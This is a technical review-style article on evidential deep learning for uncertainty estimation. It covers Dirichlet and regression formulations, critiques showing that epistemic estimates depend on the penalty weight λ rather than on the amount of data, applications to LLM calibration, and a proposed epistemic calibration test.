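If a network with ten classes outputs evidence of 40 for the first class and none for the others, S is 50, the first class has a probability of 0.82 and the uncertainty is 0.2. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) and (100, 100) both predict 50/50. The first pair corresponds to a coin nobody has tossed, with an S of 2 and an uncertainty of 1. The second corresponds to a coin that has landed heads 99 times and tails 99 times, with an S of 200 and an uncertainty of 0.01.

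The analogy with counting is loose, because the method never counts similar training examples. The network learns to output whatever amount of evidence lowers the training loss.

### The loss and the penalty

Sensoy and colleagues train the network to minimise the expected squared error of probabilities drawn from the predicted Dirichlet distribution:

loss = Σ [(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k) / (S + 1)]

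Here y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p_k is the predicted probability. The first term is the error and the second is the variance of the distribution. Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct. The parameters (1, 1), which represent no evidence for either class, give an error of 0.50 and a variance of 0.17, for a loss of 0.67. The parameters (10, 1) give a loss of 0.03, and (1, 10) a loss of 1.67. If each label is equally likely, the average loss for either (10, 1) or (1, 10) is 0.85, higher than the 0.67 for (1, 1). But adding evidence without changing the probabilities always lowers the variance term, and this later became the main objection to these methods.

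Minimising the loss can also leave some evidence for wrong classes. For example, a large loop in a picture suggests the digit 0, but some sixes have one too. If the training data contain few such sixes, the network may keep producing misleading evidence for them because doing so lowers the loss overall. Sensoy and colleagues therefore add a penalty, which resets the parameter of the correct class to 1 and then measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting distribution and the uniform one. With three classes, of which the first is correct, (20, 5, 1) becomes (1, 5, 1) and the penalty is 1.24. Cutting the misleading evidence from 4 to 1 reduces the penalty to 0.27, and removing it reduces the penalty to zero. The weight of the penalty rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, to give the network time to learn hard examples before the penalty pushes their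 evidence towards zero.

### The first experiments

In an early demonstration, Sensoy and colleagues rotated a handwritten 1 step by step. An ordinary network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, both with high probability. The evidential network's class probabilities fell sharply after about 50 degrees, and its uncertainty rose.

Networks trained on digits were tested on letters, and networks trained on five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs were tested on the other five. The evidential network's predictions had higher entropy on the unfamiliar images than those of ordinary networks, Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble. On the familiar classes, it classified 99.3% of digits correctly, the same as the ensemble, and 83% of photographs, compared with 79% for the ensemble and 84% for dropout.

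These results are weaker evidence about epistemic uncertainty than they appear. To compare all the methods on one scale, Sensoy and colleagues replaced K/S with the entropy of the class probabilities, which measures total uncertainty. The comparison also covered only unfamiliar images, so a network that was uncertain about everything would have scored well. A separate check partly addresses this concern, because accuracy on familiar images rose towards 100% when the network answered only the cases it was most certain about.

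### Regression with four outputs

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the approach to predicting numbers. Kendall and Gal's network output a prediction and a noise variance. Amini and colleagues treat the true mean and the true noise variance as unknown, and their network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, that describe a distribution over both. In this setting α is a single number, not a list of Dirichlet parameters. The distribution gives

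prediction = γ

aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

The output ν acts as a count of imaginary measurements behind the prediction. Averaging ν noisy measurements divides the noise variance by ν, so the epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν. With α = 3 and β = 4, the aleatoric variance is 2. The epistemic variance is 0.5 if ν is 4, and 0.02 if ν is 100.

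Averaging over all the possible means and variances gives the predictive distribution for the measured value y. This is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails. Its centre is γ, its squared width is β(1 + ν)/(να), and it has 2α degrees of freedom, which set how heavy the tails are. The loss is

loss = −log(Student-t density at y) + λ |y − γ| (2ν + α)

The second term penalizes evidence more heavily as the error grows. The user chooses the penalty's weight, λ, and the size of the epistemic estimate depends partly on that choice. Amini and colleagues found that as λ shrinks, the epistemic uncertainty far from the data falls towards zero, and that a large λ inflates it. They used 0.01 for a simple curve and 0.1 for images.

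In their main experiment, Amini and colleagues estimated depth in indoor photographs, using more than 27,000 training images from NYU Depth v2. The calibration error was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. The evidential network processed an image in 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 for an ensemble of five and 107 for 50 dropout samples. Its depth predictions were about as accurate as the ensemble's. Its uncertainty rose on outdoor driving scenes, roughly as much as it did with the slower methods. In a published reply to reviewers, Amini and colleagues agreed that nothing guarantees high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, and relied on their experiments as evidence for the method.

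### Why the data cannot set all four outputs

A Student-t distribution has only three parameters: centre, width and degrees of freedom. Meinert and Lavin (2021) pointed out in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* that fitting these three cannot determine four outputs. The centre fixes γ and the degrees of freedom fix α, but the width fixes only a combination of ν and β. The table shows three solutions with α = 2.

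| ν | β | Squared width | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 1.82 |

All three rows give the same predictive distribution, so no measurement can distinguish them. The data determine the total variance of 2 but not how it divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

The penalty does favour the third row, but for a reason unrelated to the data. Its factor 2ν + α is 8 in the first row, 4 in the second and 2.2 in the third, so for any given error the penalty is lowest where ν is smallest. A network that minimised the loss completely would send ν to zero and label almost all the variance epistemic.

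Yet the method often gives sensible results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) repeated one of the original experiments with 50 networks to find out why. Each network learned the curve y = x³ from 1,000 noisy points with x between −4 and 4. As in the original, the epistemic estimate was high outside that range. Meinert and colleagues found that ν falls during training at a rate proportional to the current error, and that its final value depends largely on the errors in the first few passes. The epistemic estimate therefore reflects how slowly the network learned each region. In this example, the early errors are probably largest at the ends of the range, where x³ reaches ±64, and the low values of ν there may continue beyond the data.

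The aleatoric estimate was too low even where data were plentiful, peaking at about 0.7 when the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The width of the Student-t distribution came much closer to 3. In another test, the noise variance was 100 times higher on one side of a narrow spike than on the other, and part of this difference appeared in the epistemic estimate. A modified loss that divides each error by the predicted width largely removed this effect.

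Meinert and colleagues also re-ran the depth experiment with the original code and found that the epistemic estimate was almost identical to the width of the predictive distribution, which would normally count as aleatoric uncertainty. They then trained a network that predicted only a mean and a noise variance. With longer training, its noise estimate got better at separating indoor from outdoor images, but its calibration got worse. They tentatively suggest that noise estimates are too high on unfamiliar inputs. This would fit Kendall and Gal's CamVid result, in which aleatoric entropy more than doubled on indoor scenes.

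Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin conclude that deep evidential regression is a heuristic. Differences between its epistemic scores can be informative, but the values do not measure uncertainty in any standard sense. These differences can be enough for a system that only needs to pass doubtful cases to a person. Meinert and Lavin had earlier proposed fixing the ratio between ν and the degrees of freedom, which removes the ambiguity. But the user must then choose the ratio, and the overall scale of the uncertainties is no longer learned from the data.

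### When zero evidence stops learning

A different problem is that evidential classifiers can fail to learn from some training examples. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (Pandey and Yu, 2023) identified this problem, and *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) analysed it further. A network learns from an example through the gradient of the loss, which here is the product of how the loss changes with the evidence and how the evidence changes with the network's raw score. In the standard design, every negative score gives zero evidence, so a small change in a negative score doesn't change the evidence. If all the scores for an example are negative, the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from it, even though the correct label is available.

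Smoother functions reduce the problem but don't remove it: softplus and the exponential function, two common choices, both have a slope of only about 0.007 at a raw score of −5. In an ordinary softmax classifier, by contrast, the gradient for the correct class is strongest when the network is confidently wrong.

Pandey and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training an evidential network on four handwritten digits. Its accuracy stopped at 50% because two of the digits had ended up with zero evidence. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, an evidential network of the original type reached about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 percentage points below an ordinary network.

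Their repair adds a term to the loss whenever the raw score o of the correct class is negative:

extra term = −(K / S) × o

Its gradient, treating K/S as a fixed weight, is −1 when there is no evidence and weakens as evidence accumulates, so the network can learn from examples it had neglected. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) reports that gradients also vanish in regression, where uncertainty is high, and it too adds a term to the loss. These changes let a network learn from all its data, but they don't settle whether its evidence measures ignorance, as Pandey and colleagues acknowledge.

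The Dirichlet distribution is also restrictive. Because evidence is never negative, every parameter is at least 1 and the distribution cannot have two peaks. For two classes, its variance is at most 1/12, or about 0.08. An ensemble of two members that predict 90/10 and 10/90 has an epistemic variance of 0.16, which an evidential network of this kind cannot represent. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) is one of several attempts to loosen the standard formulation.

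### Evidential training of language models

Single-pass estimates are especially attractive for large language models because sampling from them takes a lot of computation. In *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer multiple-choice questions. They argue that standard evidential training produces extremely large evidence for the correct answer, and that the original penalty cannot prevent this because it acts only on wrong answers. Their method, IB-EDL, distorts the evidence during training and penalises large values, which encourages the model to keep only evidence that helps prediction. It adds less than 2% to the computation.

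The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, of Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The Laplace method estimates uncertainty about the weights, as it does in SNGP. R-EDL is an evidential variant that replaces the 1 in e_k + 1 with an adjustable constant.

| Method | ARC-C | OBQA | SciQ | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.68 | 10.52 | 5.74 | 7.95 |
| Ensemble | 18.20 | 10.08 | 5.72 | 7.80 |
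| Laplace | 18.49 | 5.26 | 2.47 | 3.61 |
| Standard evidential | 6.52 | 8.28 | 11.13 | 6.51 |
| R-EDL | 10.09 | 4.68 | 3.18 | 2.61 |
| IB-EDL | 2.78 | 2.34 | 3.86 | 4.47 |

IB-EDL beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four sets of questions, with about the same or slightly higher accuracy. Standard evidential training almost doubled the calibration error on SciQ, to 11 points. The model answered 93% of those questions correctly, so overconfidence can explain at most 7 of those points. At least 4 points must come from underconfidence, although Li and colleagues set out to correct overconfidence.

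An ordinary training example has one label, which gives no direct information about how spread out the second-order distribution should be. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) instead used a slow "teacher" to classify each text several times with different prompts. They then trained a single-pass "student" to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits the whole set of teacher predictions. Both were versions of Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

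The student was 11 to 36 times faster, and its accuracy matched or exceeded the teacher's on all four datasets. Calibration error fell on three of them but rose from 3.1 to 9.7 points on YouTube comments. Nemani and colleagues also trained the models on Amazon reviews and measured how well each uncertainty score separated those reviews from other texts. The table gives the AUROC.

| Unfamiliar texts | Teacher, epistemic | Student, epistemic | Student, aleatoric |
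|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 film reviews | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| YouTube comments | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The student detected unfamiliar texts better than its teacher, which imitation alone cannot explain. Nemani and colleagues attribute the gain to side effects of early stopping and of the Dirichlet output. The student also did not reproduce the teacher's split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. On YouTube comments, about a third of the teacher's total uncertainty was epistemic (0.08 of 0.25), but only a twentieth of the student's was (0.03 of 0.60). The student's aleatoric score detected unfamiliar texts at least as well as its epistemic score, although the epistemic score is the one meant to detect them.

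With a different teacher, they found that a penalty pulling the student towards the uniform Dirichlet distribution worsened calibration on every dataset, raising the error on Yahoo questions from 1.2 to 15.7 points. On two datasets, the best calibration came from fixing S at the same value for every text. A model with a fixed S has the same K/S for every input, so good calibration is no evidence that a model can identify inputs with high epistemic uncertainty.

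Other recent work applies the framework without training a network from scratch. For language models that answer from retrieved documents, *EvidentialRAG* (2026) converts the retrieved passages into Dirichlet evidence, so uncertainty is high when the documents provide little support. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) converts trained models into evidential ones. It reports that multiplying a model's raw scores by a single number often makes them usable as Dirichlet parameters, and suggests that this ease may reflect a limitation of current evidential training. The paper describes the benefits of its method as largely empirical.

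## Whether evidential networks report their real ignorance

A network can learn probabilities from labels because its loss is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the network predicts the true probabilities. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the log loss averages 0.56 nats for a prediction of 75%, 0.61 for 60% and 0.65 for 90%. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) concluded that the losses in use cannot train a network to learn a second-order distribution in the same way. Each toss is a sample from the coin's true probabilities, so they can be estimated from many tosses. Learning a second-order distribution this way would require many samples of the coin's bias, but the coin has only one bias, so no such samples exist.

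### Full certainty after four tosses

Most evidential classifiers are trained on an ordinary loss averaged over the probabilities in the predicted distribution, as Sensoy and colleagues did with the squared error. If a coin lands heads 3 times in 4, a network that puts all its weight on 0.75 has an average squared error of 0.19. Predicting a distribution centred on 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.18 adds a variance of 0.03, which raises the loss to 0.22. Full certainty in 0.75 therefore gives the lowest loss, and the losses are the same for 3,000 heads in 4,000 tosses. By contrast, a Bayesian who starts by treating every bias as equally plausible reports a standard deviation of 0.18 after the 4 tosses and 0.007 after the 4,000.

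Bengs and colleagues set two minimum requirements for a second-order loss. First, the expected epistemic uncertainty must never rise as data accumulate, and must fall at some point. Second, with unlimited data, the predicted distribution must shrink to the true probability. They prove that the averaged loss fails the first requirement, because the distribution that minimizes it has no epistemic uncertainty at any sample size.

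Many methods therefore penalize concentration by adding λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted distribution and the uniform one. Bengs and colleagues prove in two theorems that the network never becomes certain, however much data it sees, if λ is too large, and that it is completely certain from the start, just as it is without a penalty, if λ is too small. They admit that neither theorem might cover some values of λ in between, although they expected tighter proofs to narrow that range.

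The theorem about small λ is wrong. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) point out that both proofs set the entropy of a fully concentrated distribution to 0. For a continuous distribution it is minus infinity, so complete certainty carries an infinite penalty and no positive λ can make it optimal. The theorem about large λ holds in a stronger form. Some uncertainty remains even with unlimited data for every positive λ, including the values between the ranges the two theorems covered.

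### What the penalty makes the network report

With log loss, a short calculation gives the exact optimum. Let f be the share of heads in the data, p a possible probability of heads, and Q the predicted distribution over p. If every toss carries the penalty, the average loss per toss is

average over Q of [−f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p)] + λ KL(Q, uniform)

This expression equals a constant plus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and a distribution with density proportional to

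p^(f/λ) × (1 − p)^((1 − f)/λ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best prediction is

Q = Beta(1 + f/λ, 1 + (1 − f)/λ)

where Beta is the Dirichlet distribution for two classes. The number of tosses, N, does not appear. The Bayesian answer is Beta(1 + Nf, 1 + N(1 − f)), and the two agree only if λ = 1/N. With λ = 0.01, the network always reports the uncertainty of someone who has seen 100 tosses.

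| Tosses | Heads | Standard deviation, Bayesian | Standard deviation, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 75 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 0.007 | 0.04 |

The reported uncertainty can rise with more data. After one toss of a fair coin, f is either 0 or 1 and the standard deviation is 0.01. With more tosses, f approaches one half and the standard deviation approaches 0.05. By this measure, the penalised loss fails the first requirement as well as the second.

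The same problem arises with any loss that scores each toss separately by a fixed rule, because its average depends only on the share of heads. Minimizing it therefore gives the same answer for 3 heads in 4 tosses as for 3,000 in 4,000. This is also true with the original penalty of Sensoy and colleagues, which does not apply to evidence for the correct class and so does not lead to the formula above.

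Lowering λ as the data grow would help, but Bengs and colleagues object that the user would then be setting the uncertainty by hand. For a single coin, λ = 1/N is an obvious choice. But a network handles many different inputs, and the relevant N for each is the number of training examples that are informative about it, which is what the evidence was supposed to estimate.

### A simulation that behaves better than the theory

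Bengs and colleagues also simulated the coin with the squared error. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 bins and computed the entropy of the best predicted distribution in bits, from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for the uniform distribution. These are their averages over ten runs with a fair coin.

| λ | 10 tosses | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
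| 0.1 | 7.38 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 8.19 | 6.43 | 4.94 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |

The row for λ = 0 shows the false certainty that the theory predicts. In the other rows, the entropy falls steadily with more data, although a penalty on every toss would keep it nearly constant. The simulation probably applied the penalty once per dataset. The entropy would then depend only on λ/N, which fits the table, where the entropy is 8.19 bits both for λ = 1 with 100 tosses and for λ = 10 with 1,000. A direct calculation with a single penalty gives the same value for both cases.

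Bengs and colleagues cite the uncertainty left after very many tosses as support for their theorems. But a Bayesian would still have about 2.7 bits of entropy after 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, so the 3.22 bits left with λ = 1 is no sign of failure. A better criticism is that the results barely change when the coin lands heads only 5% of the time. The entropy is then 3.21 bits, even though the Bayesian standard deviation is less than half as large as for the fair coin. The simulation therefore supports the claim that λ sets the level of uncertainty arbitrarily, but not the claim that uncertainty fails to fall.

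### Could a different loss work?

The 2022 results did not rule out a better loss. In a follow-up, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extended proper scoring rules to second-order distributions. Such a rule is proper if a model minimizes its expected loss by reporting its actual belief about the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss.

A coin toss shows why no loss that scores one label at a time can be strictly proper. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias both expect heads half the time. Any report therefore has the same expected loss for both of them, so the loss cannot make certainty the best report for one and ignorance the best report for the other.

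The theorems of Bengs and colleagues rule out even the weaker property for two broad groups of losses. Losses in the first group are always lower for the distribution that gives the observed label the higher average probability, which encourages overconfidence. Losses in the second group, such as strongly penalised ones, are sometimes lower for a flatter distribution even when it gives that label a lower average probability. Bengs and colleagues note that these groups do not cover every conceivable loss, but they show that a matching theorem for numerical outcomes applies to the regression loss of Amini and colleagues.

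Shen and colleagues note that this result applies only to losses that compare a second-order distribution with observed labels. If another procedure, such as an ensemble, first produces a second-order distribution, a network can learn to copy it by minimizing a standard measure of the difference between that distribution and its own.

### Comparison with retraining on fresh data

Measuring how far an evidential network's reported epistemic uncertainty is from the correct value requires a reference. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, proposed training an ordinary network many times, each time on a new dataset of the same size from the same source. The reference is the spread of the predictions for an input across these training runs, which shows how much they depend on the particular training data.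 This method works only in a simulation, where new datasets can be generated as needed.

Their main simulation had one input, x, and two labels. The probability of a positive label was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), and the training inputs ranged only from 0 to 0.5. To build the reference, they drew 100 training sets of each size (100, 500 and 1,000 examples). They then trained evidential networks with the same two hidden layers and compared the predicted distributions with the reference for x between 0 and 1, so half the test range had no training data.

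Without a penalty, the evidential networks that minimised an averaged loss estimated almost no uncertainty. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened their distributions, but these still differed substantially from the reference, most of all where there were no data. Jürgens and colleagues tried five positive values of λ between 0.001 and 0.5, and the distance from the reference remained fairly large for all five. They describe λ as setting an "uncertainty budget", a total amount of epistemic uncertainty for the training examples, regardless of how much the data warrant.

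They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples for up to 15,000 passes. Without a penalty, the Dirichlet parameters were still growing at the end, so the reported uncertainty depended on when training stopped. Another version of the loss averages the predicted distribution into a single probability and scores that. With this loss, the parameters varied widely between runs because many different parameter values give the same loss. Meinert and Lavin had found a similar problem in regression.

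The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem about penalised losses. The theorem guarantees only that some λ and some input produce a mismatch, so a well-chosen λ could still come close. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that the reference has limits too, and they decline to call it the true epistemic uncertainty. It depends on the network and the training procedure, and it misses errors that every retrained network shares, as in Young's example of ensembles that all predicted 50/50. Even so, an estimate that is supposed to shrink with more data should at least track the spread across retrained networks, which more data reduces.

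### What the evidence measures in practice

Shen and colleagues extended the coin formula to networks with any number of classes. For several common versions of the loss, the parameters that a sufficiently flexible network approaches with enough data are

α_k = 1 + p_k / λ

where p_k is the true probability of class k for the given input. The probabilities add up to 1, so the evidence adds up to 1/λ for every familiar input. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, S is 110 and the uncertainty K/S is 0.09, whether the training set held thousands of similar examples or only a few. The squared-error version also has a fixed target, but no simple formula describes it.

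Their experiments support this. When they trained evidential classifiers on increasingly large samples, test accuracy rose but epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with λ, although the noise in the data was the same.

These networks still often detect unfamiliar inputs well. Shen and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, and tested them on house numbers, clothing, photographs from other classes and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Smaller values of λ gave better detection. At λ = 0.0001, training pushes the total evidence for familiar images towards 10,000, so unfamiliar images can receive much less. Shen and colleagues compare this with energy-based detection, which trains a classifier to produce large total scores on familiar inputs and small ones on others. On this account, the evidence works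 as a familiarity score whose scale the user sets through λ.

One proposed way to restore the missing dependence on data is to train several networks on random subsets of the training set, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The resulting epistemic uncertainty fell as the amount of training data increased. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this method was among the best at detecting both unfamiliar images and wrong answers, with its clearest advantage on CIFAR-100. Prediction still takes one pass, but training requires several networks, and the final network's uncertainty estimates can at best match theirs.

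### The case for using it anyway

Many applications, such as passing doubtful cases to a person, need only a ranking of inputs by uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and suggest that it probably explains why evidential networks do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They also suspect that the scores estimate how densely the training data cover an input's features, which would make them closely related to distance-based scores, but they call for more research to confirm this. A ranking is not enough for a rule such as "collect data until the uncertainty is below 0.05", because what the threshold means depends on λ.

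The proofs also describe the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. Early stopping or a penalty can leave a network with a useful spread, and some recent users openly rely on this. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) model the chance of a click on a search result as the chance that the user looks at its position multiplied by the chance that the item there appeals to them. Their model predicts a beta distribution for each of these probabilities. They show that its likelihood is highest when every distribution collapses to a point, much as the critics had proved for other losses. They still use the method, citing the view of Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin that evidential learning is a useful heuristic, and rely on an entropy term and early stopping to prevent the collapse.

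In their experiments, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis found that the model captured epistemic uncertainty on unseen data. This result is a reasonable defence as long as users check the scores on the task at hand. But the amount of uncertainty depends partly on λ and training length, so scores from two separately tuned models are not comparable.

### A test of epistemic calibration

Retraining on fresh data is rarely possible outside simulations, so a test that needs only labelled examples would be valuable. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes one for problems with two labels. A model is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs given the same second-order distribution, the observed frequency of the positive label equals the distribution's mean. In Hoarau's restatement, the average squared distance between probabilities drawn from the distribution and the observed frequency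 must equal the distribution's variance.

The restated condition appears to test the reported variance, but the algebra in Hoarau's own proof shows that it does not:

average squared distance = variance + (mean − observed frequency)²

Subtracting the reported variance leaves only the squared error of the mean. If the mean is 0.8 and the observed frequency is 0.7, the calibration error is 0.01, whether the reported standard deviation is 0.3 or 0.001. The test therefore cannot show whether the spread is the right size. It is still stricter than ordinary calibration, because it groups inputs by the whole distribution and so can reveal that predictions with the same mean but different spreads have different errors.

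Hoarau applied the test to nine methods on CIFAR-10, split into ten tasks, each separating one class from the rest. None was an evidential neural network; the closest was an evidential nearest-neighbour classifier, which combines the labels of nearby training examples as pieces of evidence. Its error was 0.08 to 0.09, compared with 0.00 to 0.01 for both Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble. Hoarau included it only for illustration and expected it to do badly, because it does not produce the required kind of distribution. To obtain one, Hoarau drew samples from a normal distribution with the classifier's uncertainty score as its variance. By the equation above, an error of 0.08 would require means that are wrong by almost 0.3, but the classifier's ordinary calibration error was only 0.01 to 0.07. The poor score is therefore probably due more to the artificial samples than to the classifier.

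An evidential network could well pass a test of epistemic calibration error. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, training with the penalised loss (λ = 0.01) and enough data gives a mean of 0.745 and an epistemic calibration error of about 0.00002. Without the penalty, the mean would be exactly 0.75 and the error would be zero, while the network would report complete certainty.
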